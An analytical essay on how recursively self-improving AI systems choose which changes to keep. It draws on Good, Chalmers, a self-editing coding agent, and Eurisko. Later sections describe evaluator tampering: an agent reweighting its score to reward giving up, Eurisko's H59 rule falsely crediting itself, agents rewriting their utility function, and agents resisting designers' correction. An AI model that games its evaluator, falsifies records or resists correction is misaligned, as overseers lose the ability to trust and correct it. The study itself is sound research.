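# Selecting useful self-modifications in recursive self-improvement

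## The intelligence-explosion argument and the self-improvement loop

In recursive self-improvement, improvements to a system make it better at producing further improvements. The system might be one program that rewrites its own code, or a laboratory in which AI models help people design the next model. Some philosophers and computer scientists expect that if this process continues, it will lead to an intelligence explosion, in which machine ability quickly rises far above the human level. Early statements of the argument hardly mention selection, the step of deciding which changes to keep, but whether the process continues depends on it.

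### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. It runs roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
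4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repetition in step 4. Without it, there is one better machine and no explosion. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often omit this condition, though Vernor Vinge (1993) keeps it in *Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

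His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes the procedure more concretely. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend a good deal more to reach that of a baby, and a little more to reach "the baby Newton". They would then educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

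So from the start there were two routes, building a new machine and altering the existing one, and the term "self-improvement" now covers both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whatever happens to any individual program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) extends the idea to research arrangements that combine AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. Either way, an accepted change produces a successor, which is the version of the system that exists afterwards.

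### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's reasoning as a list of premises, so that a critic has to choose which one to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

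1. People will create AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after (the extension premise).
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every line of the argument also holds only if no "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest.

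He supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain seems to be a machine that people could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The extension premise rests on what he calls an extendible method, a way of creating AI that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon extend the method, and the extended method will yield AI+. Given this definition, the premise depends almost entirely on the claim that AI will come from such a method.

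Some methods are not obviously extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since even a perfect copy of a brain would be no smarter than the original. Chalmers considers direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution more promising, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. He adds that an AI made by a non-extendible method would probably help in the search for an extendible one. That seems fair, although the phrase "easily improve" presupposes that the improver can recognise an improvement.

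The amplification premise restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ $AI_1$ and its creator $AI_0$, and let $\delta$ be the ratio of $AI_1$'s intelligence to $AI_0$'s. If a system that is $\delta$ times as intelligent as its creator can design one that is $\delta$ times as intelligent as itself, then $AI_1$ can create $AI_2$, $AI_2$ can create $AI_3$, and so on. The argument requires only a finite number of generations. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase, it takes $\log_\delta 100$ generations, or 49 when each generation gains 10%. The argument in Muehlhauser (2012), a reply to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, likewise requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

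The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gives an example of how this might fail, in which a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded indefinitely, these gains total only about 21%. Each machine still designs a better one, but there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubts that they would set in so early. He observes that small differences in design ability among humans already produce large differences in what they design, and gives Turing's invention of the computer as an example.

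He also shows that the argument doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only a self-amplifying capacity that goes along with abilities people care about. A capacity is self-amplifying if increasing it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that same capacity. His candidate is programming, which suits this report because researchers have built the self-improvement loop with software that edits software.

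### Changing, improving, and improving at improving

Writers on this subject often run together three things that come apart in practice.

Self-modification is any change a system makes to the code, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), tools or rules that determine its later behaviour. The change can improve the system, make it worse or make no difference. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection without changing what the code does.

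Self-improvement is self-modification that makes a system better at something, as when a program tunes its own settings until it runs faster. It is recursive when the system also, in Yampolskiy's words, "gets better at getting better". By his account, engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but adding memory chips would not, however much faster the machine becomes.

Yampolskiy's best illustration is an optimizing compiler, a program that turns source code into a faster-running program. A compiler has source code too, so a programmer can run it on itself to produce a faster compiler. Yampolskiy suggests a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, falling to zero after a few more. These percentages are illustrative rather than measured. The gains shrink because the new compiler runs faster but is no better at finding improvements. It applies the same optimizations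 as the old one, and eventually they have nothing left to change in the compiler's own code.

Definitions of "recursive" differ in how much they require. Yampolskiy reserves the word for systems that would escape diminishing returns altogether, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. Ord uses it for any case in which AI contributes to building better AI, even if humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon stop. The wider usage is more convenient because it doesn't settle the question of an intelligence explosion by definition. It still needs a test to distinguish recursive from ordinary self-improvement. Under the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), self-improvement is recursive if a retained modification changes how the next improvement comes about.

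### The loop in four operations

Taken apart, the process consists of four operations: propose a change, evaluate it, accept or reject it, and let the resulting system run the next round. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, write it formally. Let $A_t$ be the system at round $t$, $\tau_t$ the record of what it did, and $f_t$ the feedback it received. An update mechanism $U$ proposes a candidate,

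$$\widetilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t),$$

and the next system $A_{t+1}$ is the candidate if it passes and the old system $A_t$ if it does not.

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it open files, run commands and edit code. Since that program is also code, the agent can edit it too. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) had such an agent work on its own code for fifteen rounds, at a cost of about $7,000.

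In the first step, proposing, the agent looks through the records of earlier versions, picks something to improve, and writes the change. Initially, it could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, which was slow and wasteful, but it soon wrote itself a tool that replaces only the relevant part.

To evaluate a new version, the researchers ran it on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Theirs included 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to repair, and 50 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, together with home-made tests of file editing and of finding one's way around a body of code. They then combined the results by means of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes so that one can be ranked above another:

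$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{\text{time}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, and running out of time halves the total. This $U$ is a number, unlike the update mechanism above. A problem solved for $2 in 150 seconds scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. With these weights, an instant failure that costs nothing scores 0.5, the same as a correct answer that uses the full $10 and just under the full time.

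In this system, the acceptance rule, the exact condition that a change must meet, is that the version with the highest utility so far writes the next one. The other versions remain in an archive, where the agent can consult their records. The rule matters because new versions are often worse. On the SWE-bench problems, version 12 scored 44%, version 13 scored 27% and version 14 scored 53%. Version 13 was also slower and more expensive than version 12.

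The chosen version then runs the next round with whatever tools it now has. An agent with a better editing tool uses that tool to edit itself, so improvements could compound. In round 9, the agent added a tool for finding where a piece of code defines a name, and its SWE-bench score went from 27% to 47%. Over the full run, the score rose from 17% to a best of 53%. Only the code around the agent's language models changed. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, where one of those models already did well unaided, rewriting that code brought little improvement.

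That is self-improvement by any reasonable standard, but it is harder to say whether it is recursive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats the question as open for this very agent, because benchmark gains alone do not show whether earlier changes led to better later updates. One could test this directly by having version 0 and version 14 each write a successor and comparing the two successors.

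The benchmarks and the formula together form this system's evaluator, which is whatever supplies the judgement that an acceptance rule uses. An evaluator can also be a person, another AI model, a program that checks proofs, or a reward signal. A reward is a number that a system receives as it acts, higher when things go well, and a learning algorithm normally uses it to adjust the system's behaviour. The coding agent's utility score, by contrast, only determines which version goes next and changes nothing inside the language model.

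People wrote that evaluator, but an evaluator doesn't have to be written by people. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, reports an existing distinction between bounded self-improvement, in which fixed outside criteria judge every update, and open-ended self-improvement, in which the system can also change the process that governs its own improvement. People may review each update, only oversee and control deployment, or stay out of the loop entirely. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes an agent that improved without even task tests inside the loop. Its score rose from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to the one above, though measuring that gain still required the benchmark.

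Good and Chalmers leave all four operations to the designer, whom they assume to be clever enough to carry them out. Anyone who builds the loop must specify the middle two, which are how to evaluate each proposed change and how to decide whether to keep it. Researchers have tried observed reward, formal proof and benchmark scores as the basis for these judgments, and each lets through different mistakes.

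## Why self-modification without selection does not compound

Suppose a system runs this loop without the two middle operations, so that every change it proposes becomes part of it. It will certainly change, but there is a general argument that it will not keep getting better:

1. Most possible changes to a working system do not improve it.
2. A successor inherits the changes that its predecessor kept, including the harmful ones.
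3. The successor produces the next changes, so later changes build on earlier ones.
4. Therefore capability compounds only if a filter keeps enough of the helpful changes, and few enough of the harmful ones, for the gains to outweigh the losses.

Most random edits to a program do not help, because far more arrangements of instructions fail than work. It is much less clear that this is true of the changes a competent engineer would make, and most of this section depends on that difference.

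Later versions of a system inherit its bad changes, and a bad change becomes harder to remove the longer it stays because later changes build on it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described this problem in 1961 for machines that learn. Once a machine has settled on certain properties as important, it starts to store its memories in terms of them. If other properties later turn out to serve better, the machine has to translate or abandon all those records, which Minsky thought could be very burdensome.

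The filter that selects changes can be less capable than the system that produces them. Minsky noted that a trainer can reward a learning machine without knowing how to solve the problems, as long as the trainer can detect success, failure or relative improvement.

### Where Good and Chalmers assume the filter

When I. J. Good claims that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, he assumes that it can tell which machines are better. Designing a better machine involves considering alternatives and rejecting the worse ones. If he had written "alter" instead of "design", his conclusion would not follow, because a machine can alter itself many times and end up worse.

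Chalmers builds selection into his definition of an extendible method. Extending such a method always yields more intelligent systems, but only because a change that yields a less intelligent system doesn't count as an extension.

In a later reply to McDermott, Chalmers explains that he uses extendibility only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small, finite amount is enough. For later steps, he defines $AI_{n+1}$ as a system that $AI_n$ created and that is significantly more intelligent than $AI_n$, which excludes any successor that isn't significantly more intelligent.

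This doesn't make the argument invalid. Chalmers openly makes the substantive claim that a more intelligent system has the capacity to create a system more intelligent than any its creator could produce. If that capacity includes recognising the better system, he has covered selection. But then the proportionality thesis has to cover it too, and evidence that smarter systems have more ideas would not be enough to support the thesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a related objection to the example of Turing, which is that many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems.

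### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose that 5% of a system's proposals raise its capability by 5%, and the other 95% lower it by 5%. With no filter, 100 proposals bring 5 good changes and 95 bad ones, and capability ends at

$$1.05^{5} \times 0.95^{95} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1% of the starting level.

Now add a filter that accepts 80% of the good proposals and only 5% of the bad ones. That sounds like a decent test, but the system still loses about 5%:

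$$1.05^{4} \times 0.95^{4.75} \approx 0.95.$$

Bad proposals outnumber good ones by 19 to 1, so a filter that rejects 95% of the bad ones still accepts 4.75 of them for every 4 good ones, which means more than half of the changes it accepts are harmful. If the filter accepts only 1% of bad proposals, fewer than one gets through on average for every 4 good ones, and the system gains about 16%.

Somewhere between 1% and 5% there is a break-even rate. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are good, $a$ the share of good proposals that the filter accepts, and $b$ the share of bad proposals that it accepts, which is its false acceptance rate. Because the changes multiply, it is easier to add up their logarithms. Capability holds steady when

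$$p\,a\,\ln(1.05) = (1-p)\,b\,\lvert\ln(0.95)\rvert,$$

and solving for $b$ gives

$$b^{*} = a \cdot \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\ln(1.05)}{\lvert\ln(0.95)\rvert} \approx 0.8 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 0.95 \approx 0.04.$$

So the filter has to keep its false acceptance rate below about 4%. The middle factor, the ratio of good proposals to bad ones, controls how strict it has to be:

| Share of proposals that are good | Break-even false acceptance rate |
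|---|---|
| 50% | 76% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% |

When good proposals are rare, the break-even rate falls almost in proportion to their share. The filter hardly matters when good proposals are common, and the system improves without one once they exceed about 51% of all proposals.

A filter that rejects good changes slows improvement, and one that rejected every change would leave the system as it was. Only false acceptances can make the system worse. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, halving the acceptance rate for good proposals from 80% to 40% reduces the gain from 16% to 5%.

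The example overstates the decline in one respect, since many real changes make no difference. If 5% of proposals help, 5% harm and 90% do nothing, 100 unfiltered proposals leave the system at about 99% of its starting level. The system stagnates instead of collapsing, but its gains still don't compound. The example also assumes that bad changes are as small as good ones, which understates the damage they can do. A single change that halves capability cancels about fourteen gains of 5%.

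### Friedberg's learning machine

The first part of Richard Friedberg's *A Learning Machine*, published in 1958, describes an early experiment on nearly blind self-modification. In January of that year, The Harvard Crimson reported that Friedberg had used an IBM 704 the previous summer to simulate a simpler machine called "Herman", along with a "teacher" and a "learner". The teacher checked whether Herman's program had done its task, and the learner altered the program.

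Each program had 64 instructions, which the learner at first chose at random. A typical task was to read two stored bits and write a 1 in a given place if both were 1. The learner recorded whether each run succeeded, and in each of the 64 locations it increasingly used the instruction that had been there most often in successful runs. So the machine did filter individual instructions, based on the success of whole programs.

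Friedberg reported limited success. On one of the simplest tasks he could think of, the machine failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded. Minsky estimated that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have, which means the filter slowed the search.

In the second part of the paper, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) modified the machine, compared it with versions that had no scoring mechanism, and concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn. Minsky disagreed because the modified machine still did a little worse than chance. He thought each supposed improvement had only brought it closer to chance by making the search more random, and he wanted to see a result better than chance before anyone credited the scoring.

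Minsky thought the machine failed because it could not assign credit. An instruction that fetches a number is useful only if a later instruction uses that number, so credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together, and the success of a whole program shows very little about any one line. Minsky did accept one success in the second paper, which came from splitting a problem into parts and solving them in turn, but that method didn't use the scoring.

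He contrasted this with Arthur Samuel's checkers program. A win or loss reveals little about which of the many decisions in a game were good. Samuel's program instead compared its immediate estimate of a position with the estimate it reached by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to correct itself. It could therefore learn at every move, and it reached roughly average human ability.

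Friedberg's results are weak evidence about modern systems, which rarely change themselves at random. They are better evidence that a filter is not enough unless it is applied to the right unit of change. Accepting ten bundled edits on one overall score creates a smaller version of the same problem, because the score doesn't show which edits helped.

### The reply from foresight

People who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that designers don't work this way. Engineers know what each part of a system is for, form an idea of why it falls short, and write something that ought to fix it, rather than picking from all possible changes. Chalmers relies on this contrast when he argues that people should in principle produce intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they have the forethought it lacked.

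In the worked example, a mediocre filter accepts 80% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. When one proposal in twenty is good, the system is 5% less capable after 100 proposals. If half were good, the same filter would leave it about six times as capable as when it started. And if more intelligent designers have better ideas, the share of good proposals rises as the process goes on, so the filter can be less and less accurate. On this view, selection is an ordinary part of engineering and only has to be adequate.

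Foresight should also make checking easier, because a designer can choose changes that are easy to test. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. But he accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid this difficulty.

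I find no way around the basic point that good proposals reduce the need for a strict filter.

This does not explain where the good proposals come from. A designer who drops nine ideas before writing down the tenth has already selected among them by predicting which will help. Suppose that 5% of the designer's raw ideas are good and 50% of the ones written down are. Then the designer's judgement must pass good ideas 19 times as often as bad ones, which is more selective than the test in the example, where the ratio is 16. Nobody can know that the designer's judgement is this good without comparing the designer's predictions with results.

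The results that exist are mixed. The coding agent that rewrote its own program did not choose its changes at random, but it still produced a version much worse than the one before. Chalmers himself relies on trial when he answers the objection that designing a greater-than-human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. He says people could first emulate a brain without much theory and gain the understanding later by experimenting on the emulation. Evolution worked through selection without foresight, so its success is not evidence that foresight could replace selection.

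*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose foresight was exceptionally good. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Yet the economist Robin Hanson sees no sign that these tools made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. He argues that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, puts more weight on how fast a team's output feeds back into its own work. Engelbart also lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, so the case can't settle their disagreement. But it suggests that someone can be right about the general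 direction and still have to find out by trial which small changes work.

A separate test adds most when its mistakes differ from the designer's. If the two are independent, their strengths multiply. If the test shares all the designer's blind spots, it passes every bad change that the designer missed. In the example where half the proposals are good, 100 proposals would then reduce the system to about 54% of its starting capability, instead of making it six times as capable. A system that both proposes and judges its own changes is probably closer to this extreme than one with an independent test.

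Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reaches a similar view by considering scientists. An ideally rational machine would predict the results of its actions and always take the best course, so it would need no further filter. Real minds learn quickly only because they have biases about where to look, but these biases can trap an individual in a way of thinking that no small step improves. Hall argues that a scientific community does better because its members have different biases, some of which eventually fit the problem.

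### When good proposals become scarce

Hall also reviews the record of programs that did use selection. By 2007 many AI researchers spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking a machine could improve itself without limit, because they had watched learning systems stop improving for decades. The best-known cases were AM, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko, which also searched for new rules of discovery. Genetic programming, which varies programs at random and keeps the better ones, stalled too. As programs grew more complex, the search for the next useful change became too large.

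Hall doesn't conclude that the ceiling is universal, because if it were, evolution would have faced the same growing search and stalled at single-celled life. He infers that some technique keeps narrowing the search as complexity builds up, and that programmers might be able to copy it. The inference seems reasonable, but it doesn't identify the technique.

Thorstad gives a reason to expect useful modifications to be scarce even with intelligent designers. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that these declines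 come from the problems rather than the people working on them, so handing the research to machines would not remove them. Even a small decline in each cycle of self-improvement becomes large over many cycles.

Thorstad is writing about the effort progress takes, but the scarcity of good ideas also affects selection. The better filter in the example accepts 80% of good proposals and 1% of bad ones. It produces steady gains while 5% of proposals are good, but if that share falls below about 1.3%, it does more harm than good, even with the same error rates. The system then has to test more strictly to avoid getting worse. A more capable system may well be able to do that, so the outcome depends on whether its tests improve as fast as good ideas become scarcer.

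### Errors that nobody detects

The bad changes described so far lower capability immediately, so a test can measure the loss. Yampolskiy is more worried about errors that do no immediate harm. They are very hard to detect, so they pass from one generation to the next and build on each other, much as mutations accumulate in living things. Enough of them may eventually make the system malfunction or break down completely.

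If each accepted change has a 10% chance of carrying a hidden fault, then after 50 accepted changes the system has five such faults on average, and the chance that it has none is about 0.5%. A test that measures only present performance would reject none of these changes, even if it were run many times.

Yampolskiy adds that accumulated errors can also cause mistakes in judging later generations, which is worse than an ordinary fault because it changes the filter itself. In the first worked example, damage that raised the false acceptance rate from 1% to 5% would turn a 16% gain into a 5% loss, and the system would be measuring its progress with the damaged evaluator. He cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis to explain that a system might not detect such damage because nothing sits above its top-level structures to evaluate whether a change to them was good.

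## What "useful" means, and how its definition becomes circular

A filter that keeps useful changes and rejects the rest needs a definition of "useful". People who write about self-improvement mean at least four things by it:

- a higher score on a given set of tasks
- more reward over the system's lifetime
- greater general problem-solving capacity, which includes problems that nobody has set yet
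- greater ability to make the next improvement

A change that is useful in one of the four senses is often useful in the others. For example, a better editing tool helps a coding agent repair more software faults and edit itself more easily. But two changes can rank in opposite orders depending on which sense is used.

Suppose a system earns 50 points a round on its tasks and can adopt one of two changes (the numbers are invented). Change A is a stock of recipes for its usual tasks. It raises earnings to 60 points at once, and they then grow by 1 point a round. Change B is a better method of recording and comparing the system's experiments. The record-keeping takes time, so earnings fall to 48 points, but they then grow by 3 points a round.

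| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the first round | 60 | 48 |
| Total over 11 rounds | 715 | 693 |
| Total over 21 rounds | 1,470 | 1,638 |
| Growth per round | 1 | 3 |

Change A is better for the task score, and change B is better for the ability to improve. Which one brings more lifetime reward depends on how long the lifetime is. We can't tell from the figures which is better for general problem-solving capacity, because that depends on how the system would do on other tasks, where recipes for the usual tasks might not help.

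### Usefulness as the ability to improve

Anyone interested in an intelligence explosion has reason to prefer the last meaning, since gains compound only if systems get better at improving. But defining "useful" as "better at improving" requires a definition of "improving". If improving means producing more useful systems, then a system is useful if it produces systems that produce systems, and so on, and the definition includes nothing else that any of them can do.

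A program could write a longer version of itself, which could then write an even longer version more quickly. If length counts as usefulness, this is endless recursive self-improvement, and the bare definition does not rule it out. Chalmers avoids this problem by requiring that a self-amplifying capacity go along with abilities people care about, a standard that comes from outside the circular definition.

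One way to break the circle is to judge a change by the system's task score after a fixed number of rounds. That works, but someone has to choose the tasks and the number of rounds. In the example, A and B have equal scores six rounds after the first, so a shorter wait favours A and a longer one favours B. The system also has to run all those rounds before it can decide whether to keep the change.

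### When a change can alter the standard

The definition also becomes circular if the system is allowed to modify its own evaluator. A change can then count as useful because it altered the standard, even if the system gets no better at anything.

The coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues built shows how easily this could happen. Its utility formula gave correctness half the weight. Suppose the agent could edit the weights, and it dropped correctness and split the weight equally between cost and speed. Giving up on a problem immediately, at no cost, would then score 1, the maximum, instead of 0.5, while solving one for $2 in 150 seconds would score 0.65 instead of 0.825.

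In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in present-day systems. Once a system revises its evaluation criteria as well as its methods, its score may rise only because the criteria have changed.

Some changes to an evaluator are sensible, though. The original formula can rate an instant failure as highly as a slow, expensive correct answer, so a designer might reasonably want correctness to count for more. Like the cheating edit, this one changes the weights and makes some versions score higher. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the formula's purpose, which isn't stated in the formula itself.

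### Eurisko's editable ratings

This problem arose in practice with Eurisko, Lenat's successor to his mathematical discovery program AM. Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, both to choose what to explore and to judge its discoveries for utility and "interestingness". AM eventually stalled because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat therefore treated heuristics as another field to explore, so Eurisko could create, alter and delete its own rules.

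Eurisko (Lenat, 1983) stored every concept, including its heuristics, as a record with many entries. Two of these entries recorded different kinds of usefulness. For a weapon in a war game, "Worth" measured how useful the weapon was on a ship, while "MyWorth" measured how useful the record had been to Eurisko, for example as a source of fruitful analogies. Both ran from 0 to 1,000, and the energy gun started at 500 on each. Its Worth fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to resist it. Its MyWorth fell only to 400, after Eurisko tried to find analogies with other weapons and got little from them.

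Eurisko's selection of rules sometimes worked as intended. In one case, it replaced an "and" in a successful heuristic's conditions with an "or" to make the heuristic more general. The new rule was supposed to be relevant much more often than the old one but turned out to be relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Most of these were probably too broad, so Eurisko gave each one only some chance of being followed, recorded their results, and eventually kept two, one of them in altered form.

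Another new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but couldn't see what made it so good. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 could falsify the record that Eurisko used to calculate worth, without changing the calculation itself. So both an evaluator's formula and its evidence need protection. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

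Another rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. The rule was itself machine-made, and luckily it was one of the first to be eliminated. Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would usefully rewrite the code that controlled its own work, but every attempt led to bugs. He attributed this to the program's poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

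Lenat did much of the judging himself. In 1981 Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller, though nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The design took about 1,300 hours of computing. Every twelve hours or so, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. Eurisko won again in 1982 under changed rules. The wins are good evidence that Lenat and Eurisko were effective together, but little evidence of how far Eurisko's ratings would have taken it alone.

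### Three ways out

A designer can keep the evaluator where the system cannot change it. The designer can also let the system revise the evaluator, and require each revision to do well by either the old standard or the new one. All three options avoid the circularity, but each has a drawback.

Lenat kept part of the evaluation outside the system's control, through protected code and his own regular reviews. The system cannot improve that part, so any mistakes in it last until somebody else corrects them. For instance, a reviewer who rewards only the heuristics he understands may throw out good ones he doesn't understand. This is likely to happen more often as the system becomes more capable.

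Judging by the old standard would have stopped the coding agent from dropping correctness, because a version that solves problems quickly and cheaply scores higher on the original weights than one that gives up. But it could also block the sensible reform, and so preserve a mistake in the original weights. A version that pursued correctness regardless of time and money would spend more of both, so it might score lower on those weights.

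Judging the reform by the new standard allows it, but this method would allow almost any other change too. For example, it would always approve a switch to a standard that gives everything full marks, because that standard would give the switch full marks as well.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out the consequences of old and new standards mathematically. In their model, an agent acts, receives a percept (what it observes in response), and acts again. Its utility function $u$ gives each step a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the history so far. The agent discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a value of 1 received $k$ steps from now counts as $\gamma^k$. Its discounted total can be at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma = 0.9$.

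One part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function for the next step. In a variant of the model, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the rule it uses to select actions. The agent can make any such change at any time.

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value an action. If $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$ and $u_t$ is the utility function in force at step $t$, the values are

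$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the new standard, the utility function it will have by then. The other two judge by the old standard, the function they have now. The label on each expectation shows which policy the agent assumes it will follow later. "Same" means its present policy, as if self-modification didn't affect its behaviour, and "changed" means the policy its modifications lead to.

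One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

For the hedonistic agent, no command is better than this one. Every later step will count as 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it expects the maximum value of 10 whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues prove that a change of this kind is optimal for every hedonistic agent. Afterwards the agent may play terribly, and in the worst case its only goal is to survive and keep receiving utility from its new utility function.

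The ignorant agent assumes it will go on playing as before, so it values a move with the command attached exactly as much as the same move without it. It might submit the command by accident, or damage itself in some other way.

The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, counts the lost games by its present utility function, and leaves the command alone. More generally, suppose that its first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by its first utility function $u_1$. The theorem then states that any later policy $\pi_t$ does equally well by that function on the history that actually occurs:

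$$Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\big(h_{t-1},\,\pi_t(h_{t-1})\big) = Q^{\text{realistic}}_1\big(h_{t-1},\,\pi_1(h_{t-1})\big).$$

To prove this, suppose that the current policy chooses optimally by $u_1$. If it installed a successor that acted worse after some percept, its expected value would fall, because the agent gives every percept nonzero probability. An optimal policy therefore never installs such a successor. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to it.

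This result is reassuring for the old standard, but limited. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by $u_1$ and concede that the realistic agent's good performance is therefore "nearly tautological". Their stronger claim is that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself, however it breaks ties. Earlier work by Bill Hibbard had shown only that some optimal agent does not modify itself.

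If $u_1$ is wrong, the agent will resist designers who try to correct it. If the designers meant $u_1$ to change as the agent learned more, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility.

The theorem is also of limited relevance to self-improvement because it assumes that the first policy is already optimal, so the agent has no better behaviour to find. The agent could still gain by computing the same behaviour faster, which Everitt and colleagues mention as a beneficial change, but their model doesn't count computing time. They have shown that an ideal agent can avoid harmful changes by using the old standard, but not whether a limited agent can use it to pick out helpful ones.

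### Changing the evidence instead

Another gap in the theorem is that it covers changes to the agent's utility function but not to the function's inputs, so it would not have ruled out H59. A realistic chess agent might leave its goal alone and tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

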